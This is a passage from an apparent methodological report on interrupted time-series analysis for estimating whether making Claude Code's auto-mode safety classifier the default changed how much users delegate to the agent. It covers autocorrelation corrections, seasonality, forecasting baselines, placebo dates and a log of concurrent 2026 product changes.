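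The Newey-West method keeps those lines and adjusts only the standard errors. It measures how strongly the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted lines, correlate with those from earlier weeks, up to a number of weeks back that the analyst chooses. Bottomley and colleagues list three published rules for choosing that number, which give two, two and nine for a series of 52 weeks.

Prais-Winsten changes the lines as well. The analyst fits them by OLS and estimates ρ by regressing each residual on the one before it. The analyst then subtracts ρ times the previous week's value from each week's value, both for the metric and for the time and D columns. The first week has no previous week, so the analyst multiplies its values by √(1 − ρ²) instead. An OLS fit to the transformed data gives new lines and a new estimate of ρ, and the analyst repeats the steps until ρ converges.

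After the transformation, with ρ at 0.6, the column for D in the invented series is 1 in week 41, because D was 0 the week before, and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in every later week. The estimated level change therefore depends more on the jump between weeks 40 and 41 than on any single later week. This is sensible because a lingering shock is likely to have affected both weeks, and the difference between them cancels much of it. However, an odd launch week also distorts the estimate more than it would without the transformation.

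Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) addresses a bias in the other methods' estimates of ρ. The fitted lines partly follow the noise in the data, so the residuals are smaller and less correlated with each other than the real errors. REML transforms the data so that the lines drop out, estimates ρ and the size of the noise from what remains, and then fits the lines. Analysts can add the Satterthwaite correction, which widens the intervals because the standard error is itself an estimate.

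ARIMA models are the most flexible of the five. They let this week's error depend on several earlier errors and several earlier shocks. Maximum likelihood estimates these dependencies together with the lines by choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. The simplest ARIMA model has the same error equation as Prais-Winsten. The analyst or the software can add more terms, usually chosen by comparing several models on a statistical score.

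### How the methods perform

Testing whether a method's confidence intervals contain the true effect as often as they should requires data for which the true effect is known. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) simulated such data from the model above in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*. They varied the level change, the slope change, ρ (from 0 to 0.8) and the length of the series (from 6 to 100 points, half before the interruption and half after), and generated 10,000 series for each of the 800 combinations.

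All the methods estimated the level and slope changes correctly on average. In most cases, though, their 95% intervals had coverage below 95%, meaning that they contained the true value in fewer than 95% of repeated studies. This happened because every method underestimated ρ, most severely in short series.

When autocorrelation was present, OLS's coverage got worse as the series got longer. In a short series, the fitted lines absorb part of each lingering shock. As the series grows, OLS comes closer to understating the standard error by the full amount, a factor of 2 when ρ is 0.6. Newey-West usually had better coverage than OLS, but it often stayed below 90%. Prais-Winsten's standard errors were too small but improved as the series got longer. REML did better than Prais-Winsten, but when there was autocorrelation, only REML with the Satterthwaite correction reached 95% coverage, and only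 in series of more than about 30 points. Its coverage sometimes exceeded 95%, which makes real effects harder to detect.

Turner and colleagues also evaluated the common practice of running the Durbin-Watson test and correcting for autocorrelation only if the test detects it. In series of 48 points with ρ at 0.2, the test detected autocorrelation 7% of the time. In series of 24 points, it detected even a ρ of 0.8 only 26% of the time. A negative result on a year of weekly data is therefore very weak evidence that autocorrelation is absent, and they advise against using the test to pick a method.

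They recommend OLS for series of about 12 points or fewer, because no method estimates ρ well from so few points, and REML for longer series. If REML fails to produce an estimate, they recommend ARIMA.

Bottomley and colleagues favor a different method. They simulated 2,000 series for each combination of four lengths (20, 50, 100 and 300 points) and 20 patterns of autocorrelation. The errors followed a more complicated rule than the one above, and the methods were not given that rule, which is closer to what an analyst faces. The table gives the average coverage they found for nominal 95% intervals.

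| Method | All lengths | 20 or 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| Newey-West | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| ARIMA family, error terms chosen by software | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| Prais-Winsten | 92.2% | 88.0% |
| The true error model | 82.9% | 65.2% |

The last row is surprising because, in short series, fitting the same error model that generated the data gave the worst intervals. That model has three autocorrelation terms, which cannot be estimated well from a few dozen points. Prais-Winsten did best because it estimates only one, even though its assumption about the errors was wrong.

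Bottomley and colleagues disagree with Turner and colleagues less than it seems. They left REML out of their main comparison, but they suggest using it with the Satterthwaite correction for series under 20 points. Turner and colleagues compared REML with Prais-Winsten and found REML's uncertainty estimates somewhat more accurate. Only Bottomley and colleagues compared one autocorrelation term with several, and one term did better in short series. For the 52 invented weeks, REML with one term and the Satterthwaite correction is a reasonable main analysis, with Prais-Winsten as a check. The evidence is weaker for this case because both simulations split their series evenly, while the invented series has 40 weeks before launch and 12 after, and because Bottomley and colleagues did not fit a slope change.

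Reanalyzing real data shows how often the choice of method matters in practice, which simulations can't. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed 190 published series, most of them read off printed graphs, using OLS, Newey-West, Prais-Winsten, ARIMA, and REML with and without the Satterthwaite correction. Statistical significance differed between methods in 4% to 25% of the series, depending on which two were compared. The widest gap was between Newey-West and corrected REML. The level change was significant with Newey-West but not with corrected REML in 20% of the series, and the reverse was true in 1%. The true effects are unknown, so the comparison can't show which method was right, but the simulations suggest that many of the extra significant results with Newey-West came from intervals that were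 too narrow.

In one series from the simulation paper, a hospital began cleaning rooms with dilute bleach, and researchers had 10 months of infection rates before the change and 24 after. The estimated drop was about the same whichever method Turner and colleagues used, but the p-value (the chance of a drop at least this large if the bleach had no effect) ranged from 0.002 with Newey-West to 0.095 with corrected REML. A team that chose its method after seeing the data could have reported either strong evidence of a drop or an inconclusive result. The Durbin-Watson test did not detect autocorrelation in this series.

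Longer series don't remove the problem. Bottomley and colleagues reanalyzed 155 months of hospital admissions for severe pneumonia among young children in Kenya, before and after a new vaccine. Estimates of the reduction ranged only from 26% to 28% across methods, but the confidence interval was 11.5% to 39.8% with OLS and −2.2% to 47.0% with Prais-Winsten, the most cautious method. The Prais-Winsten result was therefore compatible with the vaccine having no effect.

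### Daily or weekly data

Product telemetry is available daily, but 364 daily points give little more information than 52 weekly ones, because values on nearby days are correlated. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.9 (an invented but plausible figure), 280 days before the launch are worth about 15 independent points. Averaging those days into 40 weekly values does not change the estimate of the overall level, because the mean of the weekly means equals the mean of the daily values.

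Daily data also have a weekday pattern. Programmers do less on Sundays, so each day resembles the same day a week earlier as well as the day before. The corrections Turner and colleagues tested account only for correlation between consecutive observations, so they would miss the weekly pattern. The analyst would need to add weekday terms, a simple form of the seasonal terms used for yearly cycles.

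Weekly averages are therefore the better default, since monthly ones would be too coarse. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, suggests moving from monthly to weekly data when a study lasts only a year. Weeks should start on the day of the launch. Auto mode became the default on Friday, August 14, 2026, so a Monday-to-Sunday week would mix four days of the old default with three of the new.

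The daily series is still useful for showing whether the change happened in a day or spread over several weeks, as users updated the software or started new sessions. If it spread, the analyst can give those weeks their own term, so that they affect neither line. Bottomley and colleagues did this for the three months in which Kenya was rolling out the vaccine.

The evidence on autocorrelation comes from series unlike a weekly product metric. Of the 200 studies that supplied the 190 series, 120 used monthly data, nine weekly and three daily. The median ρ in those series, estimated by REML, was 0.2. A weekly product metric could well have a higher ρ, because many of the same people come back each week with the same projects and habits. The analyst should estimate ρ from the product's own history before the launch.

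### Shares near 0% or 100%

The projected allow-rule share passes 100% within a year because a straight line has no upper limit. The usual remedy is to fit the lines to the logit of the share, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Converted back to a share, a straight line in logits flattens as it approaches either limit. With the same starting point and initial growth, the allow-rule share would reach about 89% after a year.

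The logit also weights changes near 0% and 100% more sensibly. When an approval rate rises from 97% to 98%, users refuse a third fewer prompts, while a rise from 50% to 51% cuts refusals by only 2%. On the logit scale, the first change is about ten times as large as the second.

The invented series stays between 10% and 15%, so straight lines are accurate enough over a year, and they are easier to explain. Approval rates as high as Claude Code's 97% need the logit.

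Exponentiating a coefficient from a logit model gives an odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p), rather than p, with and without the effect. If a safeguard lifts production access from 60% to 66% of sessions, g is 0.10, but the odds ratio is 1.29. Entering 0.29 as g would nearly triple the offset. Published work is not always clear about which ratio it reports. The Korean study *Effects of the expansion of integrated maternal‐fetal intensive care centers* reports a logit model for its newborn outcomes, but its printed equation takes the logarithm of the outcome itself, which would make the exponentiated coefficients ratios of the outcomes rather than odds ratios. The safest approach is to compute the fitted share for a given week with and without the launch terms and compare the two.

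Fitting the plain logarithm of the metric is a useful alternative for shares well below 50%. The exponentiated effect then equals 1 + g.

### How many weeks are enough

Published rules of thumb for the minimum number of time points differ widely. Linden reports that a group within Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, includes studies with as few as three points on each side of the change. Meeting that criterion doesn't mean a study has enough points to detect an effect. Turner and colleagues recommend at least 24 points in total, because confidence intervals from shorter series have poor coverage whatever the method.

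Linden's simulations estimate power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, for series of 10 to 100 points with the launch a third, half or two-thirds of the way through. Results with 10 points were so erratic that Linden advises caution with anything under 20. Level changes are easier to detect than slope changes in series shorter than about 20 points, and harder in longer ones. With 50 points and a ρ of 0.5, a level change had to be about 2.5 times the weekly noise to have an 80% chance of detection.

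The invented level change of 1.2 points is 2.4 times its scatter of 0.5, so it is almost exactly at that limit. Linden's thresholds are probably too low as well, because the simulations used Newey-West, whose narrow intervals make effects look significant too easily. So an offset large enough to matter can go undetected in a full year of weekly data, and a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that users kept their old habits.

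Detecting the slope change takes longer. If the weeks were independent, the analyst would need about 27 weeks of data after the launch for an 80% chance of detecting a slope change of 0.04, and autocorrelation raises that number. Twelve weeks are enough only to detect an effect that arrives quickly.

An analyst who knows the launch date can work out these figures beforehand by simulation. The analyst estimates the noise and ρ from the data before the launch, generates thousands of artificial series with those values and a plausible effect added, analyzes each one, and counts how often the analysis detects the effect. Linden did this for a small medical practice that was about to adopt an AI transcription program and expected its weekly billing to rise gradually. The simulation showed that the practice needed 34 weeks of data, half of them after the start. Linden also advises planning for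 a higher ρ than expected, for example 0.6 or 0.7 where past data suggest 0.5.

### From plot to report

Before fitting a regression, the analyst plots the raw weekly metric and marks the dates of the safeguard launch, model releases, price changes and holidays. If the trend bends before the launch, a straight line is the wrong baseline. A model release in the same month as the safeguard needs its own term in the regression, although it may be impossible to separate the two effects.

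Next, still before the launch, the analyst writes down the metric, the week boundaries, any transition weeks, the model, the method for autocorrelation and the dates on which the effect will be reported. Writing the plan in advance matters more here than in many analyses because the choice of method alone can change the conclusion in up to a quarter of series. The two Turner papers and Bottomley and colleagues give enough guidance to choose a method before seeing any data. An analyst who writes the plan only after the launch should say so in the report.

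After the launch, the analyst fits the model with t − T in the slope term and checks that the coefficient on D matches the jump on the plot. Stata's *mixed* command can fit the model by REML, and R's *prais* package can fit it by Prais-Winsten.

The analyst then checks the residuals to see whether the fitted lines describe the data well. This means plotting them in time order, looking for long runs on one side of zero, and calculating their autocorrelation at lags of one, two and several weeks. A slow curve in the residuals from before the launch suggests that the baseline isn't straight, which correcting for autocorrelation won't fix. A strong correlation at a lag of four weeks may come from monthly billing or release schedules. If the analyst finds a problem, they report both the planned model and the revised one.

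The report should give the effect at the dates fixed in advance, in percentage points, with its interval and the counterfactual. Reporting only the coefficients makes the coding error more likely and leaves readers to calculate the effect themselves. An average over a stated period is often worth adding, because an estimate over twelve weeks is usually more precise than one for the last week alone. For the invented series, with ρ at 0.6, the main result would read: "In week 52, 14.2% of sessions had access to production, against a projected 12.6% without the safeguard, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.9)." In this example, delegation probably rose, and the data are consistent with anything from a trivial offset to one that cancels about a seventh of the classifier's benefit.

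## Handling seasonality and forecasting the baseline

The projected 12.6% for week 52 comes from extending a straight line through 40 weeks of history. Agent use also varies with the calendar, and any seasonal change that the baseline leaves out ends up in the estimated offset.

### How the calendar moves a delegation metric

Changes in total volume alone do not affect a share, such as the share of sessions with production access. If the number of sessions of every kind halves in the last week of December, the share stays the same. It changes when the mix of people and work changes, and that mix follows several calendars at once.

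Weekend sessions probably include more hobby projects, which have no live system to connect to. Many companies stop releasing software over Christmas, so their developers have less reason to give an agent production passwords. Student use rises at the start of term and falls after exams. Teams rush to ship before a quarter ends, and customers add accounts when a new budget year begins. A holiday can also move two metrics in opposite directions. If people spend the Christmas break on long personal projects, agents will run for longer without stopping, while fewer sessions will involve production systems.

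### Terms for a repeating cycle

The weekday terms that daily data need are six extra columns in the regression, one for each weekday except a reference day.

A yearly cycle is harder, because a separate column for each week of the year would use up more data than most products have. Fourier terms describe the cycle with a few smooth waves instead. One pair adds

f sin(2πt/52.18) + h cos(2πt/52.18)

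to the model, where 52.18 is the number of weeks in a year. The coefficients f and h set the height and timing of one peak and one trough. A second pair with half the period allows a second peak. A few smooth waves cannot reproduce a one-week collapse at Christmas, so the analyst also needs holiday indicators, columns that equal 1 in a holiday week and 0 otherwise. Easter and the Lunar New Year need them in any case, since their dates change from year to year.

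Another option is to subtract the value 52 weeks earlier from each week's value. A seasonal pattern that repeats exactly cancels out, and a trend of 0.05 points a week becomes a constant 2.6 points. Each difference combines two noisy values, so the scatter is about 41% larger, and the first year serves only as a reference. The seasonal pattern must also be the same size in both years, which is doubtful for a product whose user base can double in six weeks.

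### Why two years is the minimum

Suppose the metric in week t is a + bt + s(t), where s(t) is the seasonal effect of that week of the year. With only 52 weeks of data, each week of the year occurs once, so the analyst can raise b by 0.01, lower every s(t) by 0.01t, and fit the data exactly as well. The analyst therefore cannot separate trend from season.

The invented series rose by about 2 points over the 40 weeks before launch. That could be a trend, or the rising half of a yearly cycle that returns to 10% by the next autumn. If it is a cycle, the counterfactual in week 52 would be close to 10%, and the estimated effect would be about 4 points instead of 1.64.

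Once a product is more than a year old, the analyst can compare a week with the same week a year earlier. The seasonal effect cancels, leaving 52b, where b is the weekly trend. After 18 months, only half the weeks of the year have a match. The estimate of b is also right only if growth was steady. If growth was fast at first and then slowed, the analyst will mistake part of the slowdown for a seasonal effect. After two full years every week has a match, but one unusual Christmas can still distort the estimated seasonal cycle. No product released in 2025 had two years of data by August 2026, when Claude Code's default changed.

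### How a September return to work becomes a slope change

Suppose week 41 of the invented series begins on August 14, 2026, the date of that change. The 40 weeks before it run from November 7, 2025, and include no September. This time the safeguard has no effect, but summer holidays lower the share of sessions with production access. The dip starts at 0.3 points in late July, is 0.9 points in weeks 40 to 43, shrinks to 0.6 and then 0.3 as people return to work, and is over by September 18.

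Users' habits did not change during these 52 weeks, but the segmented regression, fitted without noise, gives a level change of −0.67 points and a slope change of +0.105 points a week. By week 52 the estimated effect is +0.49 points. The analyst would wrongly conclude that users were cautious when the safeguard arrived and then grew steadily bolder, which looks like risk compensation. The line after launch is too steep because it starts in the holiday trough and ends in a normal autumn, while the line before launch includes only the first three weeks of the dip.

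The false slope change is more than two and a half times the real one in the original series. With weekly noise of 0.5 points and no autocorrelation, its 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.19, so it would be statistically significant. If the safeguard did have the effect described earlier, the false and real effects would add up. The estimate for week 52 would be 2.13 points instead of 1.64, and g would be 17% instead of 13%.

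Leaving out weeks 38 to 45 gives the correct answer here because all the other weeks lie on the true lines. But an analyst without data from an earlier September would have to guess when the dip ends, and would have only seven weeks left after launch. Launching in October would avoid most of the problem.

### The Anthropic turn-length series

The fall in turn length that Anthropic reported in early 2026 shows the same difficulty in real data. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew by about 20 minutes, nearly doubling. A small group of people with unusual projects can move that percentile.

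Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline after mid-January, a doubled user base and the end of the holidays, and they imply different baselines. New users would dilute the long turns for as long as they kept arriving. If the end of the holidays caused the decline, it was a one-time return to normal, and the holidays must also explain part of the earlier rise. The near doubling compares an ordinary September with the end of the Christmas break, so it may overstate the trend. The series covers only one winter, so it can't show by how much.

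Anthropic also argued that better models were not the only cause, because the curve did not rise sharply at model releases. The published curve is a 7-day rolling average, however, which spreads any one-day jump over a week.

Suppose three releases (an invented number) had caused the whole 20-minute rise over about 100 days. Each would add nearly 7 minutes, so the averaged curve would climb by about a minute a day for a week and then stay flat for almost four weeks. A reader would notice those steps, so the averaging alone can't hide a rise that came purely from capability. It could hide a small contribution, because a 1-minute jump would add only 0.14 minutes a day for a week to a curve already rising by 0.2 minutes a day.

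A bigger weakness of the inference is that it assumes users take up each model's abilities at once. If people needed a month to switch to a new model and learn how long they could leave it alone, three releases a month apart would produce an almost straight line even if capability were the only cause. Anthropic's internal data are consistent with either explanation. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic claimed only that the rise "isn't purely" a result of capability. That is probably right, since the product and its users were changing too, but the smooth curve is weak evidence for it.

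Seven-day rolling averages are especially harmful in an evaluation of a safeguard because they turn a jump on launch day into a week-long slope. Consecutive values also share six of their seven days, which creates an autocorrelation of about 0.86 even if the days are unrelated. The analyst should use rolling averages only for plots and fit the model to non-overlapping weeks.

The study's finding that experienced users choose full auto-approval more often also needs care in a forecast. Anthropic describes a gradual increase and takes it as a sign of accumulating trust, but the heaviest users may have delegated freely from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions, the level at which the rate passed 40%, was averaging about five a day or more. The baseline for existing users should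 slope upwards even without a safeguard if trust grows with experience, but it could be flat if heavy users were always bolder. Following the same accounts over time would show which explanation is right.

### Baselines that can bend

Segmented regression is one way to forecast a metric from its own past, and any other forecasting method can replace it. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, compare forecast-based methods with methods that use untreated units. A forecast doesn't need a comparison product unaffected by the launch, which helps if a new default pushes people towards rival agents. But the metric has to be stable and predictable, an assumption they consider hard to defend over long periods.

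Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed the version that companies may know best through Google's free CausalImpact software. It replaces the fixed straight line with a level and a slope that can both drift:

level(t + 1) = level(t) + slope(t) + noise

slope(t + 1) = slope(t) + noise

If both noise terms are zero, the result is a straight line again. The analyst can add day-of-week and yearly components and a regression on control series, which are other series that tracked the metric before launch and that the launch did not affect. The software then simulates thousands of paths the metric might have taken without the launch. The gaps between the observed values and these paths give an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty.

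The forecast becomes less certain further from the launch because the level and slope drift. In an example from Brodersen and colleagues, the interval for the total effect includes zero again about five months after the intervention. A freely drifting slope suits short forecasts but can make the intervals on long ones too wide to be useful, so they also offer a version in which the slope keeps returning to a long-run average. When the outcome is a share, the analyst should report the average effect, because a sum of weekly percentages has no meaning.

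In simulations with six months of data after the intervention, the method missed a 1% increase about 90% of the time and found a 25% increase in most cases. Accuracy fell as the forecast got longer, and fell much faster when the simulated market became more erratic 90 days after the start.

They also applied the method to a six-week advertising campaign that ran in a random half of 190 US market areas. Using web searches for the industry's keywords as control series, instead of data from the other half, the method estimated 85,900 extra clicks, compared with 84,700 from a conventional analysis of the randomized areas. This is a single campaign, and the estimate depended heavily on the control series. A company that forecasts from its product's own history alone is unlikely to come so close.

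*The Machine Learning Control Method for Counterfactual Forecasting* (Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti, 2023) presents a method designed for many units with short histories, such as a few thousand customer teams with 40 weeks each. The analyst trains several algorithms on the early weeks, tests them on later pre-launch weeks, and uses the one with the smallest error to forecast each team's outcomes after the launch. The difference between a team's actual and forecast outcomes estimates the effect on that team, so the analyst can see whether the response is concentrated in, say, small companies.

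Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, points out that when a method predicts each week from the weeks before it, forecasting twelve weeks ahead requires feeding the model its own predictions, so the errors compound. Cho instead uses Gaussian process regression, which in effect fits all the reasonably smooth curves consistent with the pre-launch data. These curves diverge after launch, so the interval widens. An ordinary segmented regression has a narrower interval because it assumes the baseline is a straight line, so only the wider interval allows for a slow bend in the baseline.

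### Unbiased or accurate

Forecasters usually judge a method by how close its predictions are to the actual outcomes, and they accept a small bias if it makes the predictions less erratic. Botosaru and colleagues argue that this is the wrong priority for estimating an average effect, because averaging cancels out individual errors but not a bias that the predictions share.

A method that forecasts individual users better can forecast their average worse. Suppose two methods forecast how many hours a week each of 10,000 users will let the agent run unattended. Method A is typically off by 1 hour, and 0.8 of that is a bias in the same direction for everyone. Method B is typically off by 10 hours, but its errors are unbiased and independent across users. Method A is far better for any single user, but its forecast of the average is still off by 0.8 hours, while Method B's is off by about 10/√10,000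 = 0.1 hours.

Botosaru and colleagues propose fitting a polynomial in time (a constant, a straight line or a curve) to each user's history and extending it past the launch. If a user's behavior drifts at random, a polynomial of any order gives an unbiased forecast. If it follows a real trend, the polynomial must be at least as complex as the trend, so a constant would be wrong for someone whose delegation rises steadily. Higher orders make the estimate noisier. When the data show no obvious trend, they suggest reporting results for several orders, and if the earlier history looks unstable, using only the last few periods.

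The September problem is also a bias shared across users, so averaging over them does not remove it. A forecast can account for it only if the historical data includes it.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Time-series foundation models such as Chronos-2 and TimesFM learn from large collections of data and can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. Newer versions also accept extra columns with known future values. An analyst could add a column for the safeguard, run one forecast with it on and another with it off, and call the difference the effect.

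Tests from 2026 suggest that forecasting models may not reliably predict the effect of a company's first safeguard launch. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) built 37,665 forecasting tasks from simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks, where the true effect of every event was known. Models beat a forecast that repeated the last value by 48% to 85% when the coming event repeated an earlier one. The improvement ranged from −7% to 50% when the event's values went beyond anything in the history, as they would in a first launch. *CovNovBench* (2026) tested six pretrained models and found that they often did little better than chance at predicting even the direction of a change after a new kind of treatment.

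*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested whether such models separate causes from coincidences, using simulated data in which a hidden factor drove both the control setting and the outcome. All four models' predictions for "what if" questions largely reflected the association in the history, and three of them exaggerated the hidden factor's influence more than a plain regression did. If a company had loosened an agent's permissions during busy periods, the forecast could therefore attribute the effects of being busy to the permissions. Training on interventions helps somewhat. In *DoTime* (2026), a model trained on simulated interventions predicted the direction of effects correctly 9 percentage points more often than a model of equal size trained only on observations.

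None of these tests covers the simpler task of giving the model only the pre-launch weeks and having it forecast a metric as if nothing had launched. The model may do this well, since these models are strong general forecasters. But developers train them for accuracy, so the warning about shared bias applies, and the analyst should test the model on the product's own history.

### Placebo dates

A placebo date is an earlier week, before any safeguard existed, that the analyst treats as the launch. The true effect there is zero, so any effect the analyst estimates is error. Placebo dates can test every method in this section.

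The placebo should copy the real analysis, so if the real analysis estimates the effect in the twelfth week after launch, the placebo should too. All the placebo's weeks must come before the real launch. In the invented series, the earliest reasonable placebo launch date is week 17, which leaves 16 weeks for the baseline, and the latest is week 29. The false effects below are also invented, but their size is realistic for series with this much noise and autocorrelation.

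| Treated as launch | Weeks in the baseline | Estimated effect in the twelfth week |
|---|---|---|
| Week 17 | 16 | −1.3 points |
| Week 20 | 19 | −0.8 points |
| Week 23 | 22 | +0.2 points |
| Week 26 | 25 | +0.9 points |
| Week 29 | 28 | +0.6 points |
| Week 41 (real launch) | 40 | +1.6 points |

The false effects average about −0.1 points, so the baseline is not consistently too high or too low. They are typically about 0.8 points in size, half the real estimate. Some of this error comes from the shorter baselines, so the comparison slightly overstates the error to expect in the real estimate.

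The real estimate is larger than all five placebo estimates, but the placebo windows overlap, which weakens this evidence. For example, the windows that start in weeks 17 and 20 share nine weeks of data. Only the windows covering weeks 17 to 28 and weeks 29 to 40 have no weeks in common. If the safeguard did nothing, the real window would still show a larger effect than both of these about a third of the time.

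Cho gets more placebo tests from the same data by moving the placebo date forward one week at a time and forecasting only the next week. This gives 24 tests in the invented series. But forecasts are easiest one week ahead, so a baseline that passes may still be far off after twelve weeks. Cho therefore treats passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient.

*An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) turns the idea into a formal test. The analyst assumes that the safeguard had no effect, fits the baseline to all 52 weeks, and averages the size of the residuals in the 12 weeks after launch. The analyst then shifts the sequence of residuals one week at a time, wrapping around at the end, and repeats the calculation at each of the 52 positions. The p-value is the share of positions where the average is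 at least as large as at the original position, so it can't be lower than 1/52, or about 0.02. In the paper's simulations, fitting the baseline to the pre-launch weeks alone badly distorted the test's error rate.

Before the safeguard ships, the analyst can also run the analysis on placebo launch dates. As Brodersen and colleagues suggest, the uncertainty around the estimated effect of an imaginary past launch shows how large a real effect would have to be for the analysis to detect it. With false effects of up to 1.3 points, the analysis would miss an offset of half a point.

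All of these checks can miss a seasonal problem. The placebo windows in the invented series run only from late February to mid-August, so an error that first appears in September will not show up in any of them, and it will look like an effect in the sliding test.

The most useful placebo date for an August launch is the same week of the previous August. In the example with the summer dip, a placebo test on that date would show the false slope change of 0.105 and the false effect of 0.49 points in the twelfth week, provided the dip was the same size that year. Subtracting 0.49 from the estimate of 2.13 gives the true effect of 1.64. Both estimates are noisy, so the corrected estimate is less precise than either. If the product has no data from the previous August, analysts can sometimes account for the seasonal cycle by using the same metric from an older product, whose users keep a similar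 calendar, as a control series.

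## Separating the safeguard from other product changes

Data from the previous August can correct for a summer dip that returns every year, but not for a one-time event such as the release of a new model. If a company ships a stronger model in the same month as a safeguard, people may hand over riskier work because of the model, and the regression's estimate of the safeguard's effect will include that increase. Methodologists call this the history threat, the possibility that another event around the same time caused the change.

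### Keeping a log of changes

The analyst starts with a dated log of everything that could affect the metrics. Each entry includes the day the change took effect, the software version, the plans and platforms that received it, whether users had to turn it on, and which metrics it should raise or lower.

Some entries also need an end date. Anthropic's (2026) changelog for Claude Code shows that on August 13, 2026, the agent began checking permissions on shell commands that read their input from a file. Anthropic reverted the change the next day. The added check could have raised the number of permission prompts for a day, just before the default changed.

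The analyst should start the log well before launch because earlier changes can alter the baseline trend. Someone who looks for explanations only after seeing a jump will also tend to find ones that fit it. Dated copies of company pages are worth keeping because companies edit them. Anthropic, for example, added an update to its August announcement in October.

A public changelog is a good starting point but omits some changes. One Claude Code entry for August 8 contains only "Bug fixes and reliability improvements", and the entry for August 14 does not list the new default. Changes to prices and usage limits may also be missing. The software vendor MindStudio reported on its blog that Anthropic permanently raised weekly limits by 25% on September 14, but that this replaced a temporary 50% boost, so users' limits fell by about 17%. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) have no entry for that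 date, so an analyst should confirm the report before relying on it.

### Claude Code from March to November 2026

Auto mode had been available for almost five months when it became the default, and until then users had to choose it. It entered research preview in the week of March 23 and was offered first to Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On April 16 it opened to Max subscribers who used Opus 4.7, a model released the same day, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). It reached the Pro plan in the week of May 18 and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds in the week of June 1, according to Anthropic's weekly digests (2026).

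Anthropic released several new models during this period: Opus 4.8 on May 28, Fable 5 on June 9, Sonnet 5 on June 30 and Opus 5 on July 24. It also suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12 and restored it on July 1.

On August 7 Anthropic announced the new default and stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the classifier's tokens. The classifier's calls also stopped counting toward usage limits, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). That week's releases also let a user's sessions send each other messages and removed a cap of 200 per session on subagents, which are helper agents that do part of the main agent's work.

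The default changed on August 14 for new sessions on those four plans, except for users who had pinned another mode. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) lists other changes from the same few days:

- Forked subagents, which inherit the whole conversation instead of starting fresh, became available by default, and most subagents began to run in the background.
- The Desktop app gained a checkbox that makes an interrupted task continue when a session limit resets.
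- Newer models lost the tools with which they kept a visible list of tasks.

The following week, according to Anthropic's *Week 34 · August 17–21, 2026* (2026), Claude Code started continuing sessions automatically after a usage limit unless the user turned this off. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1.

The four digests from August 3 to 28 cover versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.250, or 31 version numbers in 26 days. There were probably fewer releases, because Anthropic skips some numbers. For instance, the April changelog lists only ten of the fourteen numbers from 2.1.101 to 2.1.114.

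Anthropic had planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise, API and cloud customers within about a month of the announcement, but it took seven weeks. According to the changelog, the change came on September 25 for cloud providers and September 28 for every remaining plan. Anthropic's documentation lists an exception for organizations that use its HIPAA configuration, which is for health data under US privacy law. Sonnet 5.5 also came out on September 28, six days after Opus 5.5, so the Enterprise launch is no easier to isolate than the August one.

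On October 22 Anthropic wrote that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, for Pro, Max and Team plans. Its release notes through November 12 do not list the change. The announcement, digests and release notes contain no figures on how Claude Code's users behaved after August 14. A company would more likely publish such figures in a separate study, so their absence from these documents is weak evidence that none exist.

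### What each change could do to the metrics

The table shows which way each change would probably push two of the metrics recommended earlier, the share of sessions with production access and interruptions per agent-hour. The directions are predictions, not measurements.

| Date (2026) | Change | Production access | Interruptions per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Opus 5 | Up | Down |
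| August 7 | Free classifier tokens | Up, if more people try auto mode early | Unclear |
| August 7 | Messages between sessions, no cap on subagents | Little change | Down |
| August 13 | Forked and background subagents by default | Little change | Down |
| August 14 | Auto mode by default | Up, if there is an offset | Down, if there is an offset |
| August 14 | No task lists on newer models | Little change | Unclear |
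| August 10–17 | Continuing after a usage limit | Little change | Down |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Up | Down |
| September 14 | Lower weekly limits, as reported by MindStudio | Unclear | Unclear |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5, which also replaces Sonnet as the default on Pro and Team Standard | Up | Down |

The interruption rate is the more vulnerable of the two metrics by a wide margin. Suppose a user watches one agent for an hour and interrupts it twice. If the agent now starts three background subagents that each work for the full hour, the user's two interruptions cover four agent-hours, and the rate falls from 2 to 0.5 per agent-hour even though the user has been just as attentive. Continuing after a usage limit has a similar effect, because the agent may resume at night when nobody is there to interrupt it. Most of the rival changes lower this rate, as an offset would, so a fall after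 August 14 is weak evidence of an offset.

Counting hours in which at least one agent was working, instead of adding up every subagent's hours, removes the first distortion. Leaving out the hours that follow an automatic restart removes the second, if the logs mark them.

Because auto mode was optional for five months before it became the default, the August estimate measures the effect of changing the default, not the effect of having the safeguard at all. People who chose auto mode in April may have grown bolder in May, and any such response is already part of the baseline's slope.

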